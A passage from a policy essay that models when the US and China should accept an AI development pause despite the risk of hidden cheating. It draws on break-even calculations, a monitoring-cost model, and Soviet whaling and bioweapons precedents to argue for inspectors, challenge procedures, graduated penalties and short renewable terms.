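Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10 points and would lose 40 if it held back while its rival secretly went ahead. Having no agreement counts as zero. If *p* is the chance that the rival cheats, signing is worth

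10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*

This is above zero only while *p* is below 10 ÷ 50, or 20 per cent.

If the government has a hedge that halves its loss, such as the ability to restart its own work quickly, signing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, and the limit rises to 33 per cent. If the hedge also reduces the value of signing by 1 point whether or not the rival cheats, the limit is 30 per cent.

The same limits can help a government decide whether to stay in an agreement. If a violation has a 5 per cent chance of being detected each year, ten years without a detection would reduce a 50 per cent suspicion of cheating only to 37 per cent, which is still too high to justify staying, even with the hedge.

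The numbers would have been very different for the United States in 1972. It had already stopped making biological weapons, so signing added little to what it would lose if the Soviet Union cheated. If the gain from the treaty was 10 and the extra loss from cheating only 2, signing was worthwhile as long as the chance of cheating was below 83 per cent.

#### The cost of an open race

The example leaves out the harm that may come from having no agreement. If an open race would probably end in war or in AI that nobody could control, the value of that race is well below zero. The table shows how this changes the limit when the other numbers stay the same.

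| Value of having no agreement | Highest acceptable chance of cheating | With a hedge that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 33% |
| −10 | 40% | 67% |
| −20 | 60% | Anything short of certainty |

People who think a race would be disastrous can reasonably accept an agreement that others would call reckless. The two groups may differ only on how bad a race would be, and agree on how likely China is to cheat.

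*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence. In public, China does not obviously act as if it wants to get there first, but it may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. If so, a government that refused to negotiate because it feared being cheated could help cause the race.

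The danger is also shared. In the model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and a catastrophe ruins both. The model has four possible results:

- If both governments fear catastrophe enough, each prefers to pause even if the other races.
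- With somewhat less fear, both would like a joint pause, but each races if it expects the other to.
- The leader may be cautious while the country behind takes the risk of racing to overtake it.
- If both fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe, both race.

Unseen cheating matters most in the second and third cases, because in the first neither side wants to cheat and in the last the two sides would not sign an agreement. Roussel and colleagues point to open letters and opinion polls as signs that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing, which would make a pause easier to sustain. But polls mostly measure public opinion, and the officials who would approve a covert project might be much less worried.

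#### When the chance of cheating depends on the agreement

The break-even example also treats the chance of cheating as fixed, although inspections and penalties should reduce it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a country that leads in AI and one six months behind. Each country can comply or cheat, and if it catches the other in time, it can restart its own work. These are the values he gives each outcome:

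| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It complies while the other cheats and gets away with it | 0.6 |

With these numbers, being cheated is only slightly worse than an open race, so signing is worthwhile unless the chance that the other country will cheat is above about 79 per cent. But without monitoring, each country would do better by cheating, so each should expect the other to cheat. Monitoring removes this incentive only if the chance of catching a cheat in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

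That is encouragingly low, but it applies only to a government that makes this calculation. A state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Better protection soon becomes expensive. In Gan's example, the most that either country would pay for monitoring would give it only about a 49 per cent chance, at the start of the pause, of catching a cheat in time. Gan chose the values and costs for illustration, so these percentages are not forecasts.

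The Soviet cases give some reason to doubt that governments calculate this way, since the whaling crews wanted bonuses and Biopreparat's founders wanted laboratories. A penalty on the whole country might not have deterred either group unless someone above them had noticed the risk and stopped them.

### Observers and awkward questions

An agreement's designers can improve the odds of detecting cheating. Independent observers would have helped most with whaling, where the evidence was in plain view on deck. Japan and the Soviet Union had exchanged observers, but both countries had violations to hide. An AI agreement would be safer with inspectors from several countries working together, paid from a common fund, so that two governments could not agree to overlook each other's breaches.

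It also matters when inspections begin. The Soviet Union supported whaling observers in principle but found reasons to delay them for years, while its competitors were already obeying the limits. A pause on AI training could avoid this problem if its limits took effect only once inspectors had access.

Observers would have been less useful against biological weapons, because a factory could look innocent until it was ordered to start production. Inspections may also reveal too much. Daley warns that AI can make inspection records more revealing, for example by working out a laboratory's research schedule from data about its chips. A government that fears this will restrict access, which makes its rival more suspicious and likely to ask for more access. Daley suggests letting the inspected party check what inspectors collected and kept.

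Governments also need a way to ask about suspicious evidence without accusing anyone. The IWC had no such procedure, and Norway kept quiet because it feared the Soviet Union would leave. If the rules had required a written explanation for every whale mark recorded under the wrong species, a clerk could have asked about the two Soviet marks in 1962 without a minister having to decide whether to risk a quarrel.

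The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that Washington and Beijing set up a way to define urgent safety concerns. The two governments could also use it to raise questions about suspected cheating, but a private channel is not enough. Gorbachev responded to Western complaints about biological weapons with denials for more than a year. A useful procedure would set a deadline for an answer and give inspectors more access if the answer was unsatisfactory.

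### Deciding on the response beforehand

The whaling countries never agreed on what would happen to a country that cheated. In 1966, after years of suspicion, they even gave the Soviet Union a larger share of the Antarctic catch. If they had agreed beforehand that a country with unexplained catch figures would lose part of its quota, cheating would at least have carried a risk for the Soviet fisheries ministry.

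Automatic penalties risk punishing a country on bad evidence. If the BWC had imposed sanctions whenever a laboratory reported a suspicious sample, yellow rain might have triggered them on evidence that most scientists now reject. Daley therefore proposes graduated consequences, starting with measures such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. He also wants a rapid challenge process, because a rival gets no useful warning if it discovers a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model.

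A government also has to be willing to carry out the response, and the powers that tolerated Germany's violations were not. In Gan's example, a country that catches its rival in time does better by restarting its own AI work than by waiting, so the threat to restart is believable. A threat of broad trade sanctions is less believable, because sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them and its exporters will object.

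### Keeping the ability to catch up

A country that can catch up quickly has less to fear from a hidden violation. It could keep its engineers employed on permitted work, keep its chips in usable condition and strengthen its computer networks against attack. The BWC similarly allowed members to develop vaccines and protective equipment, but NATO countries made little use of this option.

The ability to restart protects a country only against losses it can recover. The whaling nations had plenty of spare ships, but these could not bring back the humpbacks. If a covert AI project led to a system that nobody could control, the other side could restart its own work, but it would not help.

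A hedge can also look like cheating. Biopreparat's scientists took the defensive work at Fort Detrick as a sign that the American weapons programme had continued. Idle chips and experienced engineers could likewise worry a rival, with some reason, because the Soviet standby factories were also idle. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement by how much a country would improve its chance of winning the race by defecting first. By that test, a large cluster that can restart within days is risky if only one side has it, because that side could leave the agreement suddenly and gain weeks or months.

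Safety research is less threatening to continue. Gan finds that both countries can sustain the pause for longer if they verifiably do the same amount of it, because cooperation becomes more valuable and a secret advance less valuable. But some safety research also makes models more capable, so inspectors would have to decide which research to allow.

### How long the promise should last

Gan mainly argues that a pause becomes harder to protect the longer it lasts. The countries stop improving their AI but keep acquiring chips, and in his example their computing power doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, a secret project in the trailing country would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader has to detect the project and respond within that time.

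In the example, after about 19 months monitoring becomes too expensive for the countries to sustain the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to nearly 32 months. The limit falls to about 15 months if the leader needs one month to restart after an alarm, and to 11 months if it needs two. Faster growth in computing power also shortens the pause, so limiting the production of new chips should help prolong it.

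These dates depend on the assumption that being overtaken even briefly would be disastrous. In the same example, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because it eventually restarts with more computing power. A secret lead would matter only if the other country could use it before then, perhaps to attack computer networks. The leader would have less time if the two countries were more evenly matched. A rival with as many chips as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

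Short renewable terms would let governments adjust the limits and inspections as these times changed. They would also give a suspicious government a regular chance to leave without proving a violation. The BWC has no end date, and a member must give reasons for leaving.

But renewal also gives each side a regular chance to bargain, as the Soviet Union did when it demanded a larger share of the whale catch before it would accept observers. An AI agreement could avoid part of this problem by keeping the inspections in force while the parties negotiated new limits. Inspections should also last as long as the limits they check. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, but its ban on missiles remained, and by 2014 the United States was accusing Russia of breaking it.
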